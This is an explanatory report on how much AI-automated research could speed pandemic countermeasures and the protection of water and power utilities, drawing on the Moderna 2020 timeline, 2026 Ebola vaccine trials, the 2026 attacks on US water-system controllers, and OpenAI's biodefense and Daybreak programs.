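A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, diagnostic test or similar product used against a disease threat. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several companies developed vaccines faster than anyone had before. One of them, Moderna, published the dates of its early steps, so readers can work out how much of the time went to research labor.

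### Where eleven months went in 2020

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. A vaccinated person's cells use these instructions to make the coronavirus's spike protein, and the immune system learns to recognize it. Researchers needed the virus's genetic sequence to design the vaccine, and Chinese authorities shared it on January 11, 2020. Within two days, Moderna and a US government laboratory had settled on the vaccine's sequence.

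| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | January 11 to January 13 | 2 |
| Make, test and ship a first batch | January 13 to February 24 | 42 |
| Give the first dose in a human trial | February 24 to March 16 | 21 |
| Check safety and immune response in early trials | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Test whether the vaccine prevents disease, and review the results | July 27 to December 18 | 144 |
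| Total | | 342 |

The dates up to February come from Moderna (2020), and the date of the first dose comes from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. NIAID's *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020) gives the start of the large trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized emergency use on December 18, according to New Drug Approvals (2021).

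Design took 2 of the 342 days, so its share f in the speed-up formula is 0.006 and the maximum speed-up is a factor of 1.006. Instant design would have moved the authorization from December 18 to December 16.

Agents could also have written trial documents and analyzed results. Even if such work had filled a quarter of the time, infinitely fast agents would have cut the total only to about 257 days. Finishing in 100 days would have required a 3.4-fold speed-up, which under the formula is possible only if research labor fills at least 71% of the time.

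Much of the waiting was for people's bodies to respond. The first trial gave 45 adults two doses, 28 days apart. According to slides from Moderna (2020), before the company could start the large trial it needed safety and immune results from after the second dose, a safety report from another trial, and evidence that the vaccine protected animals and didn't make the disease worse. Researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers in the large trial had caught COVID-19 to compare the vaccinated group with the others.

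Manufacturing added little to the 342 days because Moderna prepared its factories during the trials, with US government support, before it knew whether the vaccine worked. Supplies were still short after the authorization. Moderna (2021) told a congressional committee that it had delivered 17.8 million doses to the government by the end of 2020 and just over 45 million by late February, enough to give two doses to about 7% of Americans.

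The two-day design also depended on years of earlier work. Moderna had tested mRNA vaccines on more than 2,000 volunteers in nine trials since 2015.

### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the UK government launched the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and G20 have endorsed. It sets three targets to meet within 100 days of the world recognizing a pandemic threat: an approved rapid test, a first drug treatment with emergency authorization, and a vaccine with emergency authorization that is ready for production at scale. Time lost to slow detection doesn't count toward the 100 days, and the vaccine target doesn't require anyone outside a trial to have been vaccinated by then.

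*Realising the 100 Days Mission* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites a modelled estimate from Imperial College London that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days would have prevented 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. The first COVID-19 vaccine to receive authorization took 326 days, and Moderna's took 342.

Moderna gave its first dose on day 65, and the first volunteer was due a second dose on day 93. Under the 100-day target, regulators would have had a week to judge the vaccine, with no evidence yet that it prevented disease. Doing the same steps with faster analysis can't meet the target, so most of the testing has to happen before the outbreak, on a similar vaccine.

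The mission's planners divide the 100 days into detection, development and readiness for deployment. An annual scorecard tracks preparations for 13 viruses, counting approved products, candidates in human trials, research money, and aids such as agreed product requirements. Its third edition appears in the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026), which concludes that the target is still out of reach in many areas.

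The only new approvals the scorecard lists for 2025 are a chikungunya vaccine and two COVID-19 treatments. Just one vaccine candidate, for mpox, entered the large trials known as phase 3. The gaps differ by virus. For H5N1 bird flu, the scorecard lists 18 vaccines approved by at least one regulator, but no drug that is approved or in human trials. For Hantaan virus, which can cause severe kidney disease, it lists no approved product and no candidate in trials.

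### Research before an outbreak

Viruses from about 40 known families can infect people. Researchers can develop a prototype vaccine against a representative virus from a family, then adapt it if a dangerous relative appears. They can also look for drugs that work against many members of a family. Another option is to test a vaccine platform, meaning the materials and manufacturing methods that stay the same from one vaccine to the next, as with mRNA.

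The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, supports AI design work of this kind. The designers look for changes that hold a viral protein in the shape that best provokes an immune response. CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* reports that finding these changes took three months for Lassa virus but three weeks for Junín, another member of the arenavirus family. The designers have now produced designs for 15 arenaviruses, and CEPI expects a new one to take only days or hours.

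CEPI attributes the faster work on Junín to what the designers had learned from Lassa, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of AI alone. It still shows how cheap labor could help, because a team that took three weeks per virus instead of three months could design proteins for 17 viruses a year instead of four. Many agents could also work on different virus families at once.

Automation helps more before an outbreak than during one. Once a virus is spreading, faster vaccine design saves a day or two. Between outbreaks, automated research can help produce prototype vaccines for more virus families. A tested prototype can save months because its developers already know a suitable dose, the common side effects and how to make it.

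So far, most designs for pandemic diseases have not reached human trials:

| Work | What AI did | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| CEPI's Lassa proteins | found changes that stabilize the protein | tests in several vaccine platforms |
| CEPI's H5N1 proteins | designed for current and likely future strains | designed and made, for use if a pandemic strain appears |
| Coronavirus vaccine from the University of California, Irvine | found proteins that all coronaviruses share | animal studies, with a first human trial planned for early 2027 |
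| VaxSeer, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | predicts which flu strains a vaccine should target | a test on ten past flu seasons |

The last two come from CIDRAP News' *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*. The Irvine team's software compared 15 million coronavirus sequences and picked out 10 of the virus's 29 proteins. Animal studies cut the list to three. The work took about four years, and the team's leader, Lbachir BenMohamed, guesses that it would have taken three times as long without AI. The human trial will test the resulting vaccine first as a treatment for long COVID.

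VaxSeer is the only one of the four with a good automatic check, because its developers could compare the flu strains it selected with those that later spread. Its selections beat the World Health Organization's in nine of the ten seasons, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. Better selections could make flu vaccines more effective, but manufacturers would still need at least six months to produce the vaccines.

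New vaccine proteins have to be tested by experiment. Peter McCaffrey, who directs AI work at the University of Texas Medical Branch, expects the large volume of AI research to cause a "huge amplification of the bottleneck" in the laboratory, where somebody has to make each protein and test it in cells and mice. Developers also lack data to train better models, partly because some funders won't share experimental results.

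Drugs are further behind than vaccines. Pfizer and Eli Lilly have made deals to use antibody-design software from the startup Chai Discovery, but these are general drug programs. Duxin Sun, who leads an institute for AI drug discovery at the University of Michigan, told CIDRAP News that no AI-discovered drug had yet made it through clinical trials. Among the scorecard's 13 viruses, only chikungunya, Ebola and mpox had treatments in phase 3.

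### OpenAI's biodefense program

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model built for this kind of research. In May it began giving selected developers and government teams access for defensive work. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes several early projects. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying whether the model can help its scientists choose better countermeasure candidates and connect computer simulations with laboratory results. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use it to screen altered enzymes for use in treatments. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing whether it can spot dangerous orders placed with companies that make DNA.

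CEPI also has access, including for work on Ebola vaccines. These are plans, and OpenAI's announcement includes no measurements of time saved or candidates found.

Access to GPT-Rosalind remains restricted. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) announced in September that eligible organizations anywhere could apply for it, at published prices. The restriction burdens small laboratories, but the Secretariat cites assessments that almost one in four leading biological AI tools raises immediate concerns about misuse.

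OpenAI doesn't expect the model to remove the other bottlenecks. Its action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), says that "biology is physical" and that progress also depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and public trust. OpenAI asks governments to pay for facilities to test AI-assisted results and to strengthen manufacturing and delivery.

### Can AI write the trial protocol?

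Before researchers can give anyone an experimental vaccine, they need a protocol, a detailed plan that says who can take part, what doses they get, and how staff will watch for harm. Ethics committees and regulators have to approve it. CEPI and PATH, a global health nonprofit, tested whether existing AI products could write good protocols faster. Wairimu (2026), in *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*, describes what they did:

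1. They reviewed published evidence, mapped how people write protocols now, and made a scorecard based on an international standard for clinical trials.
2. In December 2025 they invited companies to submit products, and ten did.
3. A committee of specialists scored the proposals independently, then met to agree on a shortlist.
4. Each company on the shortlist got the same outbreak scenario and had to produce a protocol, a consent form for volunteers and one other document.
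5. Reviewers judged whether the documents were complete, met the standard and would be usable in a real trial.

Several products sped up early drafting, but some of the drafts had gaps that took experts substantial work to fill. Wairimu gives no figures for the time saved or the number of errors, so the test shows little more than that the products are worth trying. CEPI and PATH are planning a controlled pilot to measure the savings.

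Even writing a trial protocol much faster might not start the trial much sooner. Moderna needed 42 days to make, test and ship its first batch, and staff can write a protocol during that time. Faster drafting would help more if doses already exist, or if several trials are waiting for the same few writers. Researchers can also draft and discuss a protocol for each virus family in advance, leaving only the details to fill in during an outbreak.

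### Ebola vaccines in 2026

An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has tested these plans. The virus is a relative of Ebola virus, and no vaccine against it has been approved. The outbreak had begun by May 29, when OpenAI mentioned it in announcing its biodefense program. By November 30 there were more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

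The University of Oxford adapted ChAdOx1, the platform behind its COVID-19 vaccine, to make a vaccine against Bundibugyo Ebola. Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) reported on July 23 that testing in people had begun. The first trial of whether the vaccine prevents disease began on November 30, at least 130 days after the first human dose. For Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, the same interval was 133 days. The similarity may be partly coincidence, because the vaccines and settings are very different, but six years of progress in AI had evidently not shortened this interval much.

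The trial's second vaccine, Ervebo, has been licensed for years against the related Ebola virus, so nobody had to design it. Yet on October 13, four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, the trial still lacked ethical and regulatory approval. CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) lists the bodies involved, including two lead research institutions, the Congolese health ministry, Africa CDC, WHO and Médecins Sans Frontières. The trial began later that month.

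It isn't clear how much of that delay was paperwork that agents could have shortened. The trial is also in a region with armed conflict, where staff may struggle to reach volunteers safely and follow them for months. But the 100-day target date passed in early September at the latest, before any vaccine had entered an efficacy trial.

In August, CEPI announced up to $16.5 million for a candidate from the Egyptian company Minapharm, the fifth Bundibugyo vaccine it has supported, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). Cheap design makes it easier to produce five candidates, but each needs its own doses and early trials, and all need volunteers at risk of infection.

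### What an exercise found, and what governments cut

At a conference in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026, CEPI, the research organization RAND and Brown University's Pandemic Center ran an exercise that asked senior health and defense officials to choose what to build before the next emergency. *New models of health-defence collaboration* (Hebbeler, Cameron and Zakaria, 2026) describes the scenario, in which an unknown pathogen appears on a docked naval ship and at a music festival in a port city. Participants had a limited number of tokens to spend on cards representing different capabilities.

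Both groups gave top priority to money agreed in advance for research, trials and manufacturing. This includes paying factories to start production before anyone knows whether a vaccine works, and keeping facilities ready to make the small, high-quality batches that first trials need. Other priorities included rapid tests, shared work on drugs, and agreements on transport and emergency approvals. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues conclude that the main barriers are "often operational rather than technical," because many of the necessary capabilities exist but nobody has connected them, funded them or practiced using them together.

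The exercise is evidence of what experienced officials think, but it didn't measure how long anything takes. The organizers chose the participants and wrote the cards in advance. CEPI, which commissioned the study, needs money for the kind of work that came first in the exercise. Its next strategy calls for $3.6 billion, of which it had secured $1.1 billion. Even so, Moderna's early factory work and the wait for the Ebola trial both fit the exercise's conclusion.

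Public funding has been moving the other way. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that research funding for priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year, leaving out two viruses new to its scorecard. The US government was the largest funder for ten of the 13 viruses, so its cuts in 2025 had a large effect:

- The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for countermeasures, ended 22 mRNA projects. The government put their value at $500 million, probably the most the contracts could have paid.
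- The National Institutes of Health closed a group of antiviral drug centers with funding of about $577 million.
- The dismantling of the US foreign aid agency put at risk a three-year, $150 million commitment to CEPI.

The UK, France and Germany have also announced cuts to global health spending or research. Funding for platforms that can serve many diseases had risen by $150 million in 2024, and BARDA's vaccine funding had risen by $382 million, which made up for a fall in industry spending. But the 2025 cuts fell partly on mRNA, the platform that made it possible to design a vaccine in two days.

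Cheap automated research can get more results from a smaller research budget. It can't replace the money needed for trials and factories, and companies have little reason to spend that money on a disease that may never spread. CIDRAP News cites a US government estimate that bringing a new vaccine to market costs $887 million on average.

### Ways to shorten the slow steps

The calculation for Moderna used fixed times for trials, manufacturing and reviews, but better science and different rules could shorten some of them. A correlate of protection might save the most time. This is a measurable immune response, such as a certain level of antibodies, that reliably predicts whether a person is safe from a disease. Regulators could use it to judge a vaccine from blood tests a few weeks after vaccination, without waiting for volunteers to fall ill.

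Scientists have established few of these correlates, and the Secretariat's scorecard found no new use of one in the past year. The Ellison Institute and the University of Oxford are using AI to look for them in data from studies that deliberately infect volunteers. This search is a promising use of cheap automated research because it can be done between outbreaks, although its predictions must be confirmed with human data.

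Regulators could also rely more on one another. The FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine on December 18, 2020, followed by Canada on December 23, the European Union on January 6 and the UK on January 8. If authorization by a trusted regulator had automatically triggered a short review elsewhere, people in the slower places could have had the vaccine up to three weeks sooner. The gain could be larger in countries whose regulators have few staff. Governments would have to agree on this before an emergency.

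Simulation may replace some animal tests. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would phase out its animal testing requirements for antibody drugs and some other drugs, and encouraged developers to use computer models and small devices that contain living human cells. Automated laboratories could ease McCaffrey's bottleneck by making and testing many proteins around the clock. Cells and animals would still take time to respond, but a laboratory could test far more candidates in each round. The UK's AI for Science Strategy includes such laboratories.

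Manufacturers can save time by keeping factories in regular use. R3 Global, a project supported by CEPI and the British and Singaporean governments, is developing a network of small plants that would make ordinary medicines between outbreaks and switch to vaccines or treatments in an emergency.

None of these measures is enough alone. If Moderna and its regulators had halved the length of every stage in 2020, the vaccine would still have taken 171 days.

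Recent failures also show why regulators hesitate to skip human trials. The antiviral drug remdesivir was a plausible treatment for Ebola, but in a large trial more patients died with it than with either of two antibody treatments. The chikungunya vaccine IXCHIQ was approved in 2023, but the FDA suspended it in August 2025 because of serious side effects, mostly in people over 65. A simulation trained only on earlier data might have missed both problems. The danger is greater for a vaccine than for a drug, because healthy people take vaccines, and a harmful one could make the public distrust the next.

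### Masks, clean air and far-ultraviolet light

Physical protection, such as masks and cleaner air, can slow an airborne disease before a vaccine or drug exists. It works without knowledge of the germ's genetic sequence, so governments can buy it years ahead. Its effect grows with each round of infection. If each patient infects three others, a single case leads to about 59,000 cases in the tenth round. If protection prevents half of the infections, each patient infects 1.5 others and the tenth round has about 58 cases.

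A respirator is a mask that fits tightly to the face and filters the air. An N95 respirator stops at least 95% of the particles in a standard test, and reusable models with replaceable filters can last much longer than disposable ones. The technology is old, and although agents might help design a more comfortable model, a government that wants to protect its hospital and power workers mainly needs factories, storage, and staff to check that each person's mask fits.

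Engineers already know how to remove particles from indoor air with filters and fresh air. An AI agent could work out from building plans where filters would help most, which might save a school district months of consultants' time. Workers would still have to install the equipment and change the filters, and someone would have to pay for the electricity.

Far-ultraviolet lamps could disinfect the air in occupied rooms, but they need more research. Ordinary germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, so installers usually keep the light away from people. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a shorter wavelength, typically 222 nanometers, which barely penetrates the skin's outer layer of dead cells. However, they produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, and regulators will want to know what years of exposure do to eyes and skin. Agents can simulate the light and airflow in a room and analyze the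 measurements, but they can't shorten the years of exposure that a long-term safety study requires.

Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because software for designing pathogens can improve much more quickly than anyone can build physical defenses. This is a good reason to build those defenses early. Respirators filter engineered viruses as well as natural ones, however quickly the viruses were designed, but they only help if factories make them before the attack.

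Scharfman and Strahle also say that many of the measures exist but lack teams to study, prioritize and deploy them. AI agents could do some of that planning. Choosing who is responsible is harder to automate. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues found that often no institution is clearly in charge of protective equipment, tests or drugs. They recommend that governments assign responsibility and funding before the next emergency.

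## Keeping water, power and other essential services running

Hospitals, vaccine factories and emergency services all need water and electricity. Water and power utilities rely on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. One common type is the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that checks sensors many times a second and switches equipment on or off according to its program. In a town's water system, a controller might start a pump when the level in the water tower falls and stop it when the tower is full.

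### How a utility differs from an office

Operational technology often stays in service for decades, long after the manufacturer has stopped releasing security patches, whereas an office can replace its computers every few years. An office can also restart its computers overnight, but stopping a controller for an update can mean stopping the pump it controls, and a faulty update can flood a building or cut off service to a town. Operators therefore have good reason to leave working equipment alone.

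Most utilities are also very small. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* counts 156,000 public water systems in the United States, more than 97% of which serve fewer than 10,000 customers. Some have a single employee. Geller (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that rural systems usually have no security experts on staff. They depend on outside vendors to install and adjust their controllers, and the vendor may be the only one who knows how the equipment is connected.

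### The 2026 attacks on US water systems

An Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting controllers at US water, energy and government organizations since at least March, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning first published on April 7 by the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies. The attackers reached misconfigured controllers over the internet, using the manufacturers' own programming software. They copied the project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and changed or deleted parts of them. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so operators might not have known anything was wrong.

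A second wave began on July 27. Within three days, water utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). These attackers locked operators out by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. Some of the affected systems flooded, and some lost pressure, which is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported that some utilities had told customers to boil their water and some had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period.

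CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in at least 12 states that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* reports that more than 30 of the targets were municipal systems in Minnesota. CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. That seems to conflict with its own alert about boil-water notices, unless it counts only larger or longer failures as significant.

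It is less clear who carried out the July attacks. The FBI and EPA named nobody. *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems*, by the National Rural Water Association and CISA, noted that the attacks coincided with the Iranian-affiliated campaign but that federal investigators had not yet attributed them. By August 20, Iran-linked groups were the main suspects, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026).

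The attackers don't seem to have needed any new software flaw. Most of the controllers were connected directly to a cellular modem, often without a firewall (Paganini 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*; SecureWorld). Federal agencies had been warning about internet-connected controllers for almost four months before the second wave, and a similar campaign in 2023 had compromised at least 75 devices. Many utilities had not applied the remedy, which was already known and freely available.

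### One fix at a water plant

Suppose a vendor connected a town's pump controller to a cellular modem so that the vendor's staff could adjust the pump from their office. Removing the danger created by this connection takes seven steps.

1. **Find the connection.** CISA warns that modems like this may be missing from the utility's records and its routine security scans. Somebody may have to go through old invoices or open the cabinet beside the pump.
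2. **Check the program.** Staff compare the project file on the controller with a copy they know is good. They also check the backup, in case an attacker has altered it.
3. **Design the change.** The modem goes behind a gateway that accepts only approved computers, and the controller gets a strong password. If the manufacturer still supports the device, the job may include a patch. If it doesn't, the utility has to isolate the device or replace it.
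4. **Test the change.** An engineer tries it on a spare controller or a simulator, including what happens if the connection drops.
5. **Prepare the plant.** Operators fill the tower, choose a time when people use little water, and make sure they can run the pump by hand.
6. **Install it.** A technician turns a switch on the controller to its programming position, loads the change, checks the project file again and turns the switch back to "run." The last check is important because the run position locks in whatever file is on the controller, good or bad.
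7. **Watch it.** Operators follow the pump as the tower empties and refills, and store a clean backup.

Agents could do most of steps 2 and 3. Software can already list the differences between two project files, and an agent could explain how each difference would affect the pump. A simulator can provide an automatic check for step 4, for example by rejecting any program that lets the tower overflow. A formal proof would be a stronger check. But both have to match the real plant, and its wiring may have changed since the diagrams were last updated.

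If the whole job takes 20 working days and the review and design take two of them, f in the speed-up formula is 0.1. Agents that did the review and design instantly would save two days. The other 18 days go to finding the modem, waiting for the vendor's technician, and waiting for a safe moment to install.

Agents would help much more if one vendor had to fix many sites. Suppose it has 40 customers, one engineer who needs two days to review each site, and two technicians who can each install one fix a day. The reviews would take 80 working days, and the technicians would spend most of that time waiting for the engineer. If agents did all the reviews in a day, the technicians could finish the 40 sites in about 20 days. Finishing any sooner would require more technicians.

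This case may be common. The FBI and EPA found that outside companies had provided several victims with similar network setups, which may have let the attackers reuse a successful method. These companies could also reuse a successful fix, so giving the agents to their engineers might protect more towns than offering them to each town separately.

### Modeling a grid before it fails

Power companies have more research to automate, because one failure can cause others far away. Suppose three parallel lines bring 180 megawatts to a city. Each carries 60 and can safely carry 80. If one line fails, the other two must carry 90 each. Protective equipment disconnects them before they overheat, and the city loses power. If the city had been using only 150 megawatts, the two remaining lines would have carried 75 each and it would have kept its power.

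Grid planners commonly require the system to survive the loss of any one major component. Checking combinations of failures is much harder, because a grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible sets of three. Computers calculate the flows, but engineers have to build the model, correct errors in old records, choose which combinations to run and interpret the results. AI agents could do much of this work, and the simulation would show automatically whether a proposed change prevents an overload. Agents could also connect models that separate organizations maintain, which would be useful because water pumps need electricity and many power plants need cooling water.

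Restoration planning suits agents for the same reason. After a complete blackout, most power plants can't start without outside electricity. Operators start the few that can, use them to power a line to the next plant, and reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand balanced. Agents could test thousands of possible sequences in simulation and prepare a plan for the loss of each important substation. Control-room staff and field crews would still have to rehearse the plans, and any new protective settings would have to be installed as carefully as the pump controller.

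A list of the three failures that would black out a city is also useful to an attacker, which gives utilities another reason to run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Transformers take years to replace

Some repairs have to wait until a factory builds a new part. A large power transformer, which changes the voltage between parts of the grid, can weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers usually build each one to order, with special steel and hand-wound copper coils, and few factories can make them. In 2024 and 2025, buyers commonly waited two to four years for one.

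If an order takes 30 months, including three months of specification and design, agents that did the specification and design instantly would cut the wait to 27 months. Agents might eventually shorten it further by helping engineers agree on standard designs that several utilities could share, but someone would still have to build the equipment.

Research on transformers is most useful before one fails. Utilities can use a grid model to find the transformers whose loss would hurt a region most, and decide which spares to buy. They then have to order the spares long before they need them and pay for equipment that may sit unused for years.

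### OpenAI's billion-dollar offer

After the water attacks, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access to its cyber models and technical help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that teams used this help to review code and settings, confirm flaws, write patches and check the fixes while the water kept running. This is the most direct evidence that AI can help a working utility, but OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities it helped or how much time they saved.

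On September 3, OpenAI announced a much larger program under the same name. The company committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, and aims to have organizations use this support within six months, by early March 2027. OpenAI gave no breakdown, and one passage of the announcement describes the full $1 billion as subsidized access. The program starts in the United States, and its priorities include water systems, grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. On September 23, OpenAI also offered Daybreak access to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure.

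Daybreak has two levels. Daybreak Blue lets verified defenders use OpenAI's main commercial models for common security work. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized cyber models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI and its partners also announced more than 35 products and services that use these models. These products and services may suit a utility that already pays a security company.

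The announcement includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat warnings and helps thousands of public organizations respond to attacks. An initial group of water systems and other public bodies will get Daybreak access, guided training and hands-on help. The pilot will last six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Center for Internet Security (2026), MS-ISAC's parent organization, plans to publish guidance and lessons from the work. It says participants will vary in size, region and experience. That range should help show whether the method works for a utility with no security staff.

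By early December, halfway through the six months, OpenAI appeared to have published no figures for how much of the billion dollars defenders had used, and there seemed to be no results from the pilot. In September, OpenAI said 2,000 organizations and workspaces already had access to Daybreak, but these included security companies and police forces, and the figure predates the new program. OpenAI had also held two meetings for utilities. The participants in the second together served more than half of the US population, so they must have included many large companies, which need the help least.

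A billion dollars would pay for more than 800 projects like OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel. To use it all in six months, defenders would have to spend about $5.5 million a day. A town's water system has very little code of its own to scan, so either larger organizations will use most of the money, or much of it will go to training and support, or defenders won't use it in time.

### What credits can't buy

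The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that OpenAI's commitment consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. A town can't use a credit to buy a gateway, pay a technician to visit the pump or hire a second operator. A credit that lasts six months also doesn't help much with equipment that will need attention for another 20 years. If OpenAI values the credits at its normal prices, the program costs the company less than a billion dollars.

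Under a separate agreement, OpenAI will charge verified federal, state, local and tribal bodies half price for Daybreak Blue from October 2026 to the end of 2028. That gives a city-owned utility more time, but it still has to pay the other half. A utility that wants credits from the billion-dollar program must apply, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor a particular timeline.

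Even free help takes up staff time. With Microsoft's sponsorship, the Cyber Readiness Institute offered water utilities a free course in basic security and hoped to enroll up to 200. Only 72 began it and 43 finished. The course should take about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer because they were short of staff. When the institute asked what might stop them from acting on the training, they most often named a lack of security personnel (26 responses) and a lack of money (24). A lack of guidance, the gap an AI model could most easily fill, came third with 13. These answers came mostly from utilities that had finished, so the ones that dropped out may have been even more short-staffed or short of money.

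The institute recommends more hands-on help and says that utilities with a coach were much more likely to finish, but its evidence for that difference is shaky. Twelve of the 72 utilities worked without a coach, and the completion rate it gives for the other 60 implies that 46 of them finished, though it reports only 43 finishers in total. The survey answers are better evidence for hands-on help than the completion rates.

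In April, the EPA said that improvements often mean changing procedures rather than buying expensive equipment, so small utilities with few technical resources can still become much safer. Setting a password, for example, costs almost nothing. For a fix like that, an agent that explains each step to a town's only operator might help more than a hardware grant, but the operator would need to know that the problem exists and trust the agent.

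Reaching that operator is hard to automate. The institute telephoned more than 1,100 utilities, and only a handful started the course. Recruiting through water associations worked far better, and more than half of the utilities that joined this way finished, compared with a third of the others. An agent could find every exposed controller in a state and write to each owner by the next morning. But many owners would probably ignore a message from a stranger, and they would be right to do so if it asked for access to a pump.

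The Water Watch Center, which opened in August, pays security firms to watch rural utilities' networks for intruders and advise their staff, at no cost to the utilities. It has the advantage that utilities already know the National Rural Water Association, which runs it with DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers. By November the center was helping utilities in 26 states, and more than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). It provides some of the skilled people that utilities lack, but so far only to a tiny fraction of the country's water systems.

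Governments are also running trials. Texas, which has more than 7,400 public water systems, is leading a cybersecurity pilot that the White House chose as a model for other states, according to TXCC's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*.

### Would the CSIS strategy help?

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a mid-2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out a national plan for using AI in cyber defense. Google's charitable arm paid for the project. Kuntz and Williams, who wrote the plan, expect China to have models as capable as the best American ones within about a year, if it doesn't already. They want organizations to use AI to find and patch unknown flaws, ideally within a few months, and then have AI systems continuously watch for attacks and repair weaknesses.

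Under the plan, the federal government would decide which flaws to fix first, share general patches and provide experts for unusual systems. Congress would require or reward scanning and patching, and fund it for groups that can't afford it, including local utilities. CISA would design a better system for tracking breaches, and a new research center would handle most of the data. The plan also supports a 30-day government review of new AI models before release.

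Continuous monitoring would have been more useful against the July attacks than a search for unknown flaws. The controllers were open to anyone who found them, so such a search would not have stopped the attacks. An AI system could easily detect that a controller's password had changed in the middle of the night, and might warn other utilities before the attackers reached them.

Automatic repair is a much worse fit. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to keep each controller's switch in the run position so that nobody can change its program remotely. This also stops an AI system from patching the controller until someone goes to the site and turns the switch. Utilities probably shouldn't give up this protection to get faster patches. A mistaken repair can also do more harm here than on an office computer, because a faulty patch to a pump's controller could leave a town without water.

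CSIS hopes that small organizations will become safer as they move their data to large cloud companies. This may protect a utility's billing records but not its pump controllers, which have to stay beside the pumps.

The less novel parts of the plan come closer to addressing what holds utilities back. CSIS accepts that older industrial systems will need expensive, custom-made solutions, and that the best results for AI defenses still come mostly from pilots and controlled settings. Federal experts could help with design and testing, and money from Congress could pay for technicians and new controllers. On August 5, the American Water Works Association had asked congressional leaders for strong federal support (AWWA, 2026). But the plan specifies no amount, and even with a generous grant, utilities would need time to train staff and install equipment. CSIS hopes to use a lead of several months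 for repairs, which is probably enough for a software company but looks very short for a utility that has to wait for a vendor, a quiet week and perhaps a new controller.

CSIS also thinks utilities will need some pressure as well as money and expertise. The Cyber Readiness Institute found a mild form of pressure during its pilot. Wastewater operators in New York must take regular training to keep their licenses, and the state agreed to count the institute's security course as four hours of that training.

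## Whether defenders would pay for the work and use it in time

Unlike New York's wastewater operators, many people who could protect others get nothing for doing so, and cheaper research doesn't always change that.

### Why cheap protection can go unfunded

Suppose 10,000 companies use the same open-source library, and each can expect to lose $500 a year to attacks on the library's flaws. A proof that rules out those flaws would cost $20,000 and last a year, until the code had changed too much. Together, the companies would save $5 million, 250 times the cost. But each would save only $500, so none has a reason to pay $20,000 by itself, and each can hope that another will.

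If agents cut the price to $2,000, the proof becomes a much better bargain for the group but still isn't worth the price to any one company. Only below $500 would a single company buy it for its own use, and everyone else would then get it free. Philipp's low AI fees suggest that some proofs may already be nearly that cheap, although his supervision would cost much more.

Successful protection is also hard to see. If a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, an official who serves for four years has a 92% chance of never facing one. If none comes, many voters will think the money spent on preparing was wasted, even if spending it was the right decision. And if officials do stop an outbreak early, nobody can identify the people who would have fallen ill.

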